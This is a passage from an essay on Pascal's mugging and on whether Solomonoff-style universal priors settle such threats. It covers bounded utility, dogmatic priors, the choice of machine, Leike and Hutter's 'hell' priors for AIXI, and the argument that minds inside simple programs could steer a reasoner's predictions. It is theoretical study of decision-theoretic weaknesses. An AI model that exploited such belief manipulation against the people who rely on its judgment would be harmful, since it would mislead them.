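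The calculation also leaves out the complexity penalty. If the story takes 1,000 bits to describe, the expected number of lives after the portal opens is only about 10^-292. If a life is worth a million times as much as five dollars, paying makes sense only after about 980 bits of evidence. That is well below the ceiling, but the evidence would have to rule out tricks and hallucinations just as strongly.

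Even with the larger estimate, the listener passes only half of the test. In Mennen's horse race, this listener would pay the stranger but still ignore his tip, at any odds. Similarly, the physicists might act to protect the future that the colleague's equations describe, but they could not believe in it.

### Admitting that the prior was wrong

Yudkowsky says he would react differently. Before any miracle, he would refuse to pay, and he accepts that refusing commits him to a probability of around 1/3^^^3. If the sky then opened, he would pay, offer another twenty dollars in return for some further requests, and listen carefully as the stranger explained where Yudkowsky's estimate had gone wrong. He would discard the old probability rather than multiply it by a likelihood ratio.

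His reason is that well-calibrated people should almost never meet strong evidence for something they had considered nearly impossible. Suppose you give a specific claim a prior of 10^-100 and see evidence that favors it by 10^10 to 1. Bayes' rule raises the probability to 10^-90, which is still negligible. But if the claim is false, evidence that strong turns up at most once in 10^10 trials. It is much more likely that you misjudged the prior or the strength of the evidence.

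An ideal reasoner would have no such mistakes to correct, because it would already know everything its assumptions imply. People don't, and Yudkowsky compares the revision to learning some mathematics. Suppose someone asks you how likely a theorem X is, and you say 50%. They then show you a lemma Y that seems true and obviously implies X. You now give 90% to X and Y together, which is more than you first gave to X alone, and you raise X to 91%. Your axioms have not changed, but you have a better idea of what follows from them.

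*Fine-Grained Evidence* (Yablo 2026) gives some support to this kind of change through a different argument. Ordinary Bayesian updating is rigid, meaning that when you learn that E is true, you keep all the probabilities you had conditional on E. Yablo argues that a different rule is preferable if learning E also changes your view of how E came to be true. Someone who sees the portal may well change their mind about what could produce such a sight, and on this account they need not be irrational.

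Yudkowsky wanted a prior that could go into an AI, and proposed that the AI also be able to reconsider it in this way. He conceded that this part of the proposal was "formally a tad underspecified". It leaves open how improbable an event has to be before the AI can revise its prior, and what should replace that prior.

### Miracles that are only imagined

The stranger then points out that the opening in the sky was imaginary and that the two of them are still standing in an ordinary alley. But Yudkowsky has just admitted that he would take the claim seriously if he saw the portal, and the likelihood ratio from seeing it could not exceed the ceiling. The stranger concludes that the claim must already have a probability of at least one over that ceiling, or 10^-(10^26) by Yudkowsky's figure. The lower ceiling strengthens the stranger's argument by raising this minimum to about 10^-(3.8 × 10^16).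 Multiplying either probability by 3^^^3 lives still gives an expected value of practically 3^^^3 lives.

This argument from hypothetical updates does not depend on the ceiling. If H is the stranger's claim and E is the portal, the rules of probability require that

P(H) ≥ P(E) × P(H | E)

If you think the portal has a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing, and you would give the claim a one-in-1,000 chance after seeing it, then you must already give the claim a probability of at least 10^-12. So anyone who would be even slightly persuaded by a miracle they consider possible has to pay now.

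The argument works even if you are only slightly open to being persuaded by evidence. A Boltzmann brain is a brain, complete with false memories, that forms by chance from randomly moving matter. One rough estimate puts the probability that a given piece of matter forms an exact copy of your brain at e^-(10^66). Suppose that, if the stranger took you through the portal for several days, you would then think it more likely that he was honest than that you were a Boltzmann brain imagining the trip. Then even before the trip, his claim has a probability above about 10^-(10^66), and an offer to save a googolplex lives is worth far more than five dollars.

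Someone who applies a leverage penalty can reject the premise. Yudkowsky expects that in a finite world with 3^^^3 people, Boltzmann brains would be much more common than people who can affect all the others, so even after the trip you should think you are probably imagining it. This position is consistent, but it is the same answer the Muggle gives.

Yudkowsky accepts the premise but rejects the conclusion. He admits that his probabilities are inconsistent, but considers this acceptable for a mind with limited computing power. He would revise the prior if someone actually showed him the portal, but not if they only asked him to imagine it.

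The theorem example supports only part of this. It explains why you may change your mind after seeing the lemma, and why you need not have anticipated the change. But you can learn from a lemma just by thinking, without anything happening in the world. By thinking about the portal, Yudkowsky has likewise already learned that he would regard 1/3^^^3 as a mistake if it appeared. He can no longer say that he has not foreseen the revision, and he gave the portal a probability only somewhat less than one in a billion. He still lacks a rule for deciding when a foreseen revision should change his probabilities now.

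His better defense may be the one he gives earlier in the dialogue. The stranger asks whether he could make 3^^^3 statements and be wrong only about once. He says he could not, but that this is no reason to raise the probability of every claim someone thinks up, because the total would then exceed 1. A person who expects to make mistakes still doesn't know which claims they have underestimated, and a real miracle would show them one. However, the universal prior already keeps the total from exceeding 1 without penalizing large populations, so his argument defends small probabilities in general, but not one as small as 1/3^^^3.

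Inconsistent probabilities can also make you lose money whatever happens. Suppose you think the portal has a one-in-a-billion chance of opening and the claim has a 1/3^^^3 chance of being true, but you would raise the claim's probability to one in 1,000 if the portal opened. A bookmaker pays you $0.00000001 for a ticket that pays him $1 million if the claim is true, and charges you $0.0000009 for a bet that pays you $900 if the portal opens. You consider both prices fair or better. If the portal never opens, you lose a little less than a ten-thousandth of a cent. If it opens, you win $900 but will pay $1,000 to buy the ticket back.

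Zvi Mowshowitz addressed this kind of exploitation in *Reply To (Eliezer Yudkowsky): Pascal’s Muggle Infinitesimal Priors and Strong Evidence* (2017), which also appeared as *Pascal's Muggle Pays*. He argued that a good decision procedure should not accept every bet at odds it considers fair, and that people who think like traders update when someone offers them a bet. His probabilities jump as soon as the stranger speaks, from odds that take several up-arrows to write to odds that take only one. The portal then raises them to a number he can write without an exponent.

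Once the portal opened, Mowshowitz would pay, even if he were 99.999999999% sure that he was dreaming, hypnotized or insane, which he would still think was probably the case. He passes the test, but only by breaking the same rules of probability as Yudkowsky. One reader suggested that ordinary updating explains part of the change, because a tear in the sky is strong evidence against fraud, while poorly dressed strangers with wild stories are so common that such a story is hardly any evidence against it.

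### Defending a prior that evidence cannot move

Critics call a prior dogmatic if it gives a claim so little probability that no attainable evidence could make it credible. Some people think we should accept such a prior anyway. In *Notes on Pascal's Mugging*, Gwern defends a prior that falls in proportion to the size of the claim, arguing that this bounds the losses. Gwern divides the mugging into two problems, a flaw in the agent's beliefs and how to handle improbable events with high payoffs.

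A more ambitious defense compares dogmatism with Occam's razor. Suppose a coin has landed heads 99 times in a row. If you began by treating all 2^100 sequences of 100 tosses as equally likely, the next toss is still 50% likely to be tails, because exactly two sequences fit what you have seen, one ending in heads and one in tails. We could not learn anything without assuming in advance that regular sequences are more likely, so we accept that assumption even though no experience can justify it without presupposing it. On this defense, someone with unbounded utilities likewise cannot make decisions unless their prior penalizes high stakes, so they should adopt the penalty. If the world does not fit the penalty, they would have failed without it too.

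The comparison is helpful, but its last step seems wrong. If the world had no regularities, no other prior would have done better. But if the stranger really can save a googolplex people, the dogmatist was not doomed, and would have done enormous good by accepting the portal as evidence.

When the stakes are infinite, finite penalties are not enough, and the dogmatist has to assign a probability of exactly zero. One objection is that if you woke up in what looks like the heaven of the Bible, you would have to remain certain that it will end, even after millennia. One reply is that an infinite heaven can have a positive probability, and only your power to affect infinite value needs a probability of zero. Another is that probabilities describe how a person will choose between gambles, not how strongly they believe anything. On that view, a zero means only that you will ignore the possibility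 when you act, which makes dogmatism a decision rule much like ignoring small probabilities.

Dogmatism is also avoidable, whereas nobody has found a way to learn from experience without favoring some patterns over others. Someone who bounds their utility can keep the universal prior unchanged and refuse to pay a stranger whose story takes 1,000 bits to describe. They can still come to believe him after a little over 1,000 bits of evidence, however many lives he names.

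## Whether description length fixes a definite prior for such claims

The figure of 1,000 bits for the stranger's story is an assumption. Nobody has written the program, and its length would depend on the universal machine that runs it. Anyone who says the threat has a prior of 2^-1000 has to say which machine they mean and how they know that no shorter program exists.

### A machine with the threat built in

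The invariance theorem limits how far machines can disagree. For any two universal machines U and V, there is a constant c such that

|K_U(x) − K_V(x)| ≤ c for every object x

Because U is universal, some program, called an interpreter, makes U imitate V. If you put the interpreter in front of V's shortest program for x, U prints x. So K_U(x) is at most K_V(x) plus the length of the interpreter. The same argument works with U and V swapped, and c is the length of the longer of the two interpreters.

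In *Stationary Algorithmic Probability*, Müller shows how much a record's weight can depend on the choice of universal machine. On an ordinary machine, a record of a million coin tosses has a weight of about 2^-1,000,000. He defines a second machine that prints this record if its input is the single bit 0. If the input starts with a 1, the second machine ignores that bit and runs the rest on the ordinary machine. It can therefore run every program the ordinary machine can, with one extra bit of input, so it is also universal, but it gives the record a weight of more than 1/2.

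The same trick works for the stranger. Suppose that on an ordinary machine, a program for our world takes 600 bits, and a program for a world that looks the same but in which the stranger's threat is genuine takes 1,600. Now build a second machine that produces the world with the threat when its input is 0:

| | Ordinary machine | Rigged machine |
|---|---|---|
| Our world without the threat | 600 bits | 601 bits |
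| Our world with the threat | 1,600 bits | 1 bit |
| Odds on the threat | about 10^301 to 1 against | about 4 × 10^180 to 1 in favor |

Someone who used the rigged machine would be practically certain that the threat was genuine, and would pay even if their utility function were bounded. The invariance theorem still holds, because the rigged machine can imitate the ordinary one with one bit, and the ordinary machine can imitate the rigged one with a little over 1,600. A constant of that size hardly matters when compressing a billion-bit file, but it can completely change the prior of a 1,600-bit story.

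### Vast stakes on every machine, but no fixed verdict

No choice of machine removes the basic problem. A machine that added a googol bits to the description of every threat would offset 3^^4 victims but not 3^^5. The designer must fix the extra length in advance, and the stranger can then name a number large enough to outweigh it. The weights on every universal machine also have a computable lower bound, so de Blanc's theorem covers them all.

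But the choice of machine can determine whether the vast stakes favor paying or refusing. Suppose again that the shortest program in which the stranger kills if you refuse is 1,000 bits long, and the shortest in which he kills if you pay is 1,001. Counting only these two programs, the difference in prior weight is about 5 × 10^-302 in favor of paying. On a machine that makes the first program two bits longer and leaves the second unchanged, the difference is about 2 × 10^-302 in favor of refusing. Either difference is overwhelming when multiplied by 3^^^^3 deaths.

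A less strange machine than the one with the threat built in is enough. We can take any machine and add a last step that swaps "if you pay" and "if you refuse" wherever the output describes what beings outside our world will do. The new machine gives every threat the same weight the old one gave its reverse. If the old machine favored paying, the new one favors refusing by the same amount, even when we count all the longer programs. The swap might take about a hundred bits to describe.

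Our experience that people usually do what they say does not favor the unreversed threat, because the two machines agree about everything that happens inside our world, where all our experience comes from. This is a version of the philosopher Nelson Goodman's riddle about emeralds, which Neth (2022) applies to the universal prior in *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction*. Something is "grue" if it is green and someone has already observed it, or if it is blue and nobody has. Every emerald that anyone has seen is both green and grue, but the two descriptions imply different colors for the next one. Whether "always green" or "always grue" has the shorter program depends on the machine. Similarly, "beings keep their word" and "beings in our world keep their word and beings outside it do the opposite" fit the same evidence. Most people would find the first simpler, but the invariance theorem does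 not show that they are right.

Considering only short programs does not help either. If a reasoner ignores every program longer than 10,000 bits, their decision will usually depend on the remaining hypothesis with the largest population at stake. Measuring length on a different machine can push that hypothesis's program just over the limit. The decision then depends on a different hypothesis, which may favor the opposite action.

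The repairs from earlier sections make the choice of machine matter much less. If a bounded utility function never counts any number of lives as more than 10^20 times the first, and a life is worth a million times as much as five dollars, a 1,000-bit story falls short of justifying payment by a factor of about 10^275. Another machine would have to shorten the story by about 914 bits to change the decision. With the combined complexity and leverage penalties instead, the figure is about 980 bits. Two machines that nobody designed with the stranger in mind may well differ by less than that, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it, because an interpreter for an everyday programming language can take millions of bits.

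### Fear of a hell that nobody visits

A badly chosen universal Turing machine can also ruin an agent's decisions when no stranger makes a threat and the stakes aren't vast. Leike and Hutter (2015) prove this for Hutter's ideal agent AIXI in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, where utility is bounded because all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

They begin with any policy that a program can carry out, such as refusing every request for money. They then define an environment that behaves as the agent's original prior expects as long as the agent follows the policy. If the agent deviates, it receives a reward of 0 forever, which they call hell. They mix this environment with the original prior in a ratio of 1 to ε, where ε is a small number. The mixture is still a universal prior, because every environment keeps some weight.

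With ε equal to 0.01, the agent assigns a probability of about 99% to ending up in hell if it deviates from the policy. Deviating is therefore worth at most about 0.0099, so the agent follows the policy whenever it expects the policy to earn more than 0.01. Leike and Hutter call this a dogmatic prior. Experience does not weaken it, because the hell environment predicts the same observations as the original prior until the agent deviates. The same construction works if the policy is to pay every stranger who asks.

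Their other construction makes an agent indifferent if it cares only about its first m steps and has two possible actions at each step. The first m bits of every program act as a mask. Wherever the mask has a 1, the machine treats the agent's action as the opposite one. All masks are equally likely, so the agent's actions don't affect its expected reward, and paying the stranger is exactly as good as refusing him.

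The choice of machine matters much less for prediction. Leike and Hutter point out that when the universal prior is used to predict a sequence that some program generates, changing the machine changes the number of errors by at most a constant. AIXI also learns to predict the results of its own policy, but it may not learn what would have happened if it had acted differently. Similarly, a person who always refuses to pay never finds out what would have happened if they had paid.

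### The search for a natural machine

Müller tried to rule out rigged machines by measuring how easily machines imitate one another. In his example, the rigged machine needs one bit to imitate the ordinary one, but the ordinary machine needs about a million bits to imitate it.

Suppose you feed random bits to a machine, and after each bit you ask which machine would treat the remaining input the same way. This gives a random walk from machine to machine. If the walk included only Müller's two machines, it would move from the rigged one to the ordinary one with a probability of about 1/2, and back with a probability of about 2^-1,000,000. In the long run, it would spend almost all its time at the ordinary machine. Müller hoped to weight each universal machine by its long-run share of the walk's time, then average the machines' priors into one.

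He proved that no such shares exist for the full set of universal machines. He constructed an infinite sequence of machines in which machine number i leads to the next with probability 1 − 2^-i. The chance of following the sequence forever is at least 0.28, so the walk may never return to where it started. Smaller sets of machines do have long-run shares, but someone has to choose which set to use.

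Müller also gives a reason to think that every similar attempt will fail. The strings that a machine prints can be assigned to the things they describe in many ways. For example, a description of a box of gas could list either the particles' positions or their velocities first. Changing the assignment only renames the things described, but it changes which of them have short programs. For any set of machines that seems natural, another set with renamed outputs has the same mathematical properties. Exchanging "if you pay" and "if you refuse" is a renaming of this kind.

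A defender could reply that a complicated renaming is unnatural. To make this precise, they could accept only machines that have short interpreters on some reference machine and can imitate it with a short interpreter too. Leike and Hutter object that this still leaves the choice of reference machine open. Their figures suggest that it would not exclude much either. With ε at 0.01, the machine with the dogmatic prior can imitate the original with 7 extra bits. In the other direction, the interpreter has to describe little more than the original machine, the policy and ε, and "refuse everyone" is a simple policy.

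Finney worried in 2005 that one universal Turing machine (UTM) might make heads more probable than tails while another did the reverse, although these probabilities can't both be correct. He hoped one machine would eventually stand out as the "unit UTM", with all the others as variants of it. He admitted that this might sound unlikely and that he had no better solution.

Besides criticizing UDASSA, Carlsmith assessed the universal distribution itself. The best argument he could find for it starts from the fact that probabilities add up to at most 1, so at most 1,000 programs can have a probability of 1/1,000 or more, and at most a million can have one of 1/1,000,000 or more. Since there are infinitely many programs, sufficiently long ones must be improbable, whichever machine runs them.

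He recognized that this argument proves much less than people usually assume. The probabilities could rise with length over any finite range before they start to fall, and nothing requires each extra bit to halve them. A prior that gave a particular 1,600-bit story more weight than any 10-bit program would satisfy the argument. Carlsmith thought the universal distribution might be valuable but considered the case for it far from conclusive. This matters a great deal for the mugging, because the halving rule is what makes a 1,000-bit story so improbable.

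### Agreement in the long run

Defenders of the universal prior often answer that the choice of machine stops mattering as evidence accumulates. Neth explains the theorem behind this reply. If two priors agree about which events have probability zero, then their largest disagreement about any event shrinks toward zero as they learn from the same data, except on sequences that together have probability zero. Universal priors meet the condition, because each gives every string at least a fixed fraction of the weight that any other gives it. (The theorem requires proper probabilities, so the weights first have to be rescaled to add up to 1.)

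This is a good reply when the question is whether the sun will rise tomorrow, but it is much weaker for the stranger's threat. The theorem concerns the sequence of observations, which does not include the fate of people in a simulation you never see. Even if you could eventually observe their fate, you have to decide today. And if the probabilities assigned by two machines came to within one part in a trillion of each other, the remaining difference multiplied by 3^^^^3 deaths would still be large enough to reverse the decision.

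### A length that nobody can look up

Even after choosing a machine, you could not calculate the threat's prior, because K is uncomputable. To confirm that the story takes 1,000 bits, you would have to show that no shorter program produces it. There could be nearly 10^301 shorter programs, and no general method can tell whether one that is still running will eventually print the story.

You can approximate the prior from below by running more and more programs for longer and longer and adding the weight of each one that produces the story. The total never exceeds the prior, but you cannot tell how far below it the total still is. This favors the stranger, who needs only a lower bound, over a person who wants to call the story negligible and needs an upper bound.

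However, the stranger also needs the threat as stated to be more probable than the reversed threat, and lower bounds on the two probabilities do not settle which is larger. Suppose that after a long search, the shortest program found for the threat as stated is 1,400 bits and the shortest for the reversed threat is 1,410, so paying seems right. If a 1,390-bit program for the reversed threat is found the next day, refusing seems right instead. There is no general way to know when the last such change has happened.

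Rescaling the weights into proper probabilities makes the prior harder to approximate. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows that the rescaled prior is only limit computable, which means that a program can produce estimates that converge on the right value but may move away from it along the way.

A person who uses an approximation as their actual prior faces the problem that gives Neth's paper its title. In 1963, the philosopher Hilary Putnam showed that every computable prior gives probability zero to some infinite sequence of bits that a program can generate. The program computes the prior and, at each step, outputs the bit that the prior considers less likely. The prior never gives the next bit a probability above 1/2, so it gives the whole sequence a probability of zero.

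Different computable priors can fail on different sequences. For example, one prior might treat every bit as a fair coin toss. Putnam's method, applied to this prior with ties resolved as 0, produces an endless string of zeros. Another prior might assign that string a probability of 1. However many zeros appear, the first prior gives the next zero a probability of 1/2 and the second gives it a probability of 1, so their predictions never converge.

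Computable approximations to the universal prior could also disagree forever. Neth cites a 2018 result by Nielsen and Stewart that if one prior gives positive probability to something another rules out, it must also give positive probability to the same evidence driving the two toward maximal disagreement. Defenders therefore cannot both use long-run agreement to answer the worry that the prior depends on the choice of machine and use computable approximations to answer the worry that it is uncomputable.

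One objection is that the approximation is only a calculating tool and the person's real prior is the uncomputable one. Neth replies that any physical agent can probably represent and act on only a computable prior. This seems right for most purposes, since it is hard to say what would make an uncomputable prior yours if nothing you did depended on the part you could not compute.

Another way out is to require all acceptable approximations to share the same blind spots. Neth rejects this because it is the kind of prior assumption about the world that Solomonoff's method was meant to avoid. Someone who wants to refuse the stranger might accept such an assumption, for instance by ruling out worlds that need too much computation. But then the refusal would depend mostly on the assumption about computation, not on description length.

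### "Magic" and "people worth caring about"

"Magic powers from outside the Matrix" is much shorter in English than as a program because speaker and listener share a lot of knowledge about minds, intentions and power. The program would need a rule, written in terms of physics, for recognizing whether you have handed over the money.

This does not by itself show that program length is the right measure. As Neth notes, simplicity depends on which operations a language treats as primitive, and a universal machine could treat "magic" as one. To imitate such a machine, an ordinary computer would need an interpreter that contained much of what an English speaker knows. That makes the machine seem unnatural by the ordinary computer's standard, but in the machine's own language, the laws of physics might be a complicated way to describe a world without magic.

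The better argument for program length comes from experience. Physicists have found short equations that predict a very wide range of observations, while explanations in terms of spirits have predicted very little. This is a good reason to trust machines on which those equations are short. But it supports only a general preference for mathematical simplicity, which is far too broad to settle a dispute over a few bits.

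The description must also specify victims who are people who matter, since simulating 3^^^^3 pebbles would harm nobody. In the earlier discussion of duplicate minds, a commenter suggested that worlds worth caring about need long descriptions because human values are complicated. If that were true, the stranger's short program could not put so much at stake.

The difficulty is that a program may need to describe those values only once. It could go through all possible minds in order of size, apply a test for whether each is worth caring about, and simulate the ones that pass until it reaches N. Its length would be roughly

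length of the test + K(N) + a constant

The test gets no longer as N grows. It would have to be about 1.2 × 10^13 bits long, or 1.5 terabytes, to offset 3^^4 victims, and human values might conceivably be that complicated. Offsetting 3^^5 victims would take a number of bits that is itself 3.6 trillion digits long, which is far more than anything about human beings could require.

Someone might answer that no human-sized test could determine what matters in a mind of size 3^^^3. The other commenter's short program, in which humanity grows into a mind large enough to judge, avoids this problem only if we would accept that mind's judgment, and it isn't obvious that we would or should.

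The first commenter could also make a stronger claim, that the value of a world never exceeds its description length. This would defeat the stranger, since a 1,000-bit story would have a prior of about 10^-301 and could put at most 1,000 units at stake. But the whole sum could still diverge, as it does when utility equals description length.

### Inhabitants of simple programs

A program can state simple laws and let minds evolve, as they did in our world, instead of describing a mind directly. Paul Christiano argued in 2016 that such minds could deliberately influence the universal prior, and Mark Xu set out a version of the argument in 2020.

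Some short programs run simple worlds for a very long time, and intelligent beings may appear in a few of them. Suppose these beings work out that somebody elsewhere makes decisions with a universal prior, and work out which parts of their own world a short program would be likely to read as its output. They could then arrange those parts to match what the person has observed so far, and continue with whatever would lead the person to act as the beings wish. The program that runs their world and reads the output would then be a hypothesis about the person's observations, and it may be short.

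Invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose the honest explanation of your observations takes 600 bits for the laws of our world and 820 bits for a locator, for a total of 1,420. The other world has simpler laws, which take 400 bits, and specifying the region where its inhabitants write takes another 100. They imitate 2^800 different people there, so picking out the stream that matches yours takes 800 more bits. The total is 1,300 bits, which gives their hypothesis 2^120 times the weight of the honest one. They can imitate fewer people than a locator has to distinguish because they only imitate those who are about to make important decisions. But if they had to imitate 2^1000 people, the total would be 1,500 bits, and the honest explanation would have 2^80 times the weight of theirs.

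If the argument is right, the probability that somebody outside our world cares about your choice may be far higher than 2^-1000. This does not show that you should pay, because such beings might want you to refuse or might not care about five dollars, and different groups could want opposite things.

The beings may not have much influence, for several reasons. To imitate our observations, they would have to simulate our world or find some shortcut, whereas a program that runs our world directly would not need to go through theirs. They would also need to guess which universal machine the person uses, since it determines which of their messages have short locators. An unusual machine might protect its user, but the beings could concentrate on the machines that people are most likely to choose. The speed prior would penalize their hypothesis for the computation their world needs, and a practical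 approximation that never runs programs for that long would not include it at all.

False hypotheses also lose weight whenever they predict wrongly. A universal predictor's total error is limited here too, so these beings could mislead the person only a limited number of times before the evidence counted heavily against them. This protects ordinary predictions considerably, but it is much less reassuring if a single decision can have unlimited stakes, because the beings could predict everything correctly until that decision came.
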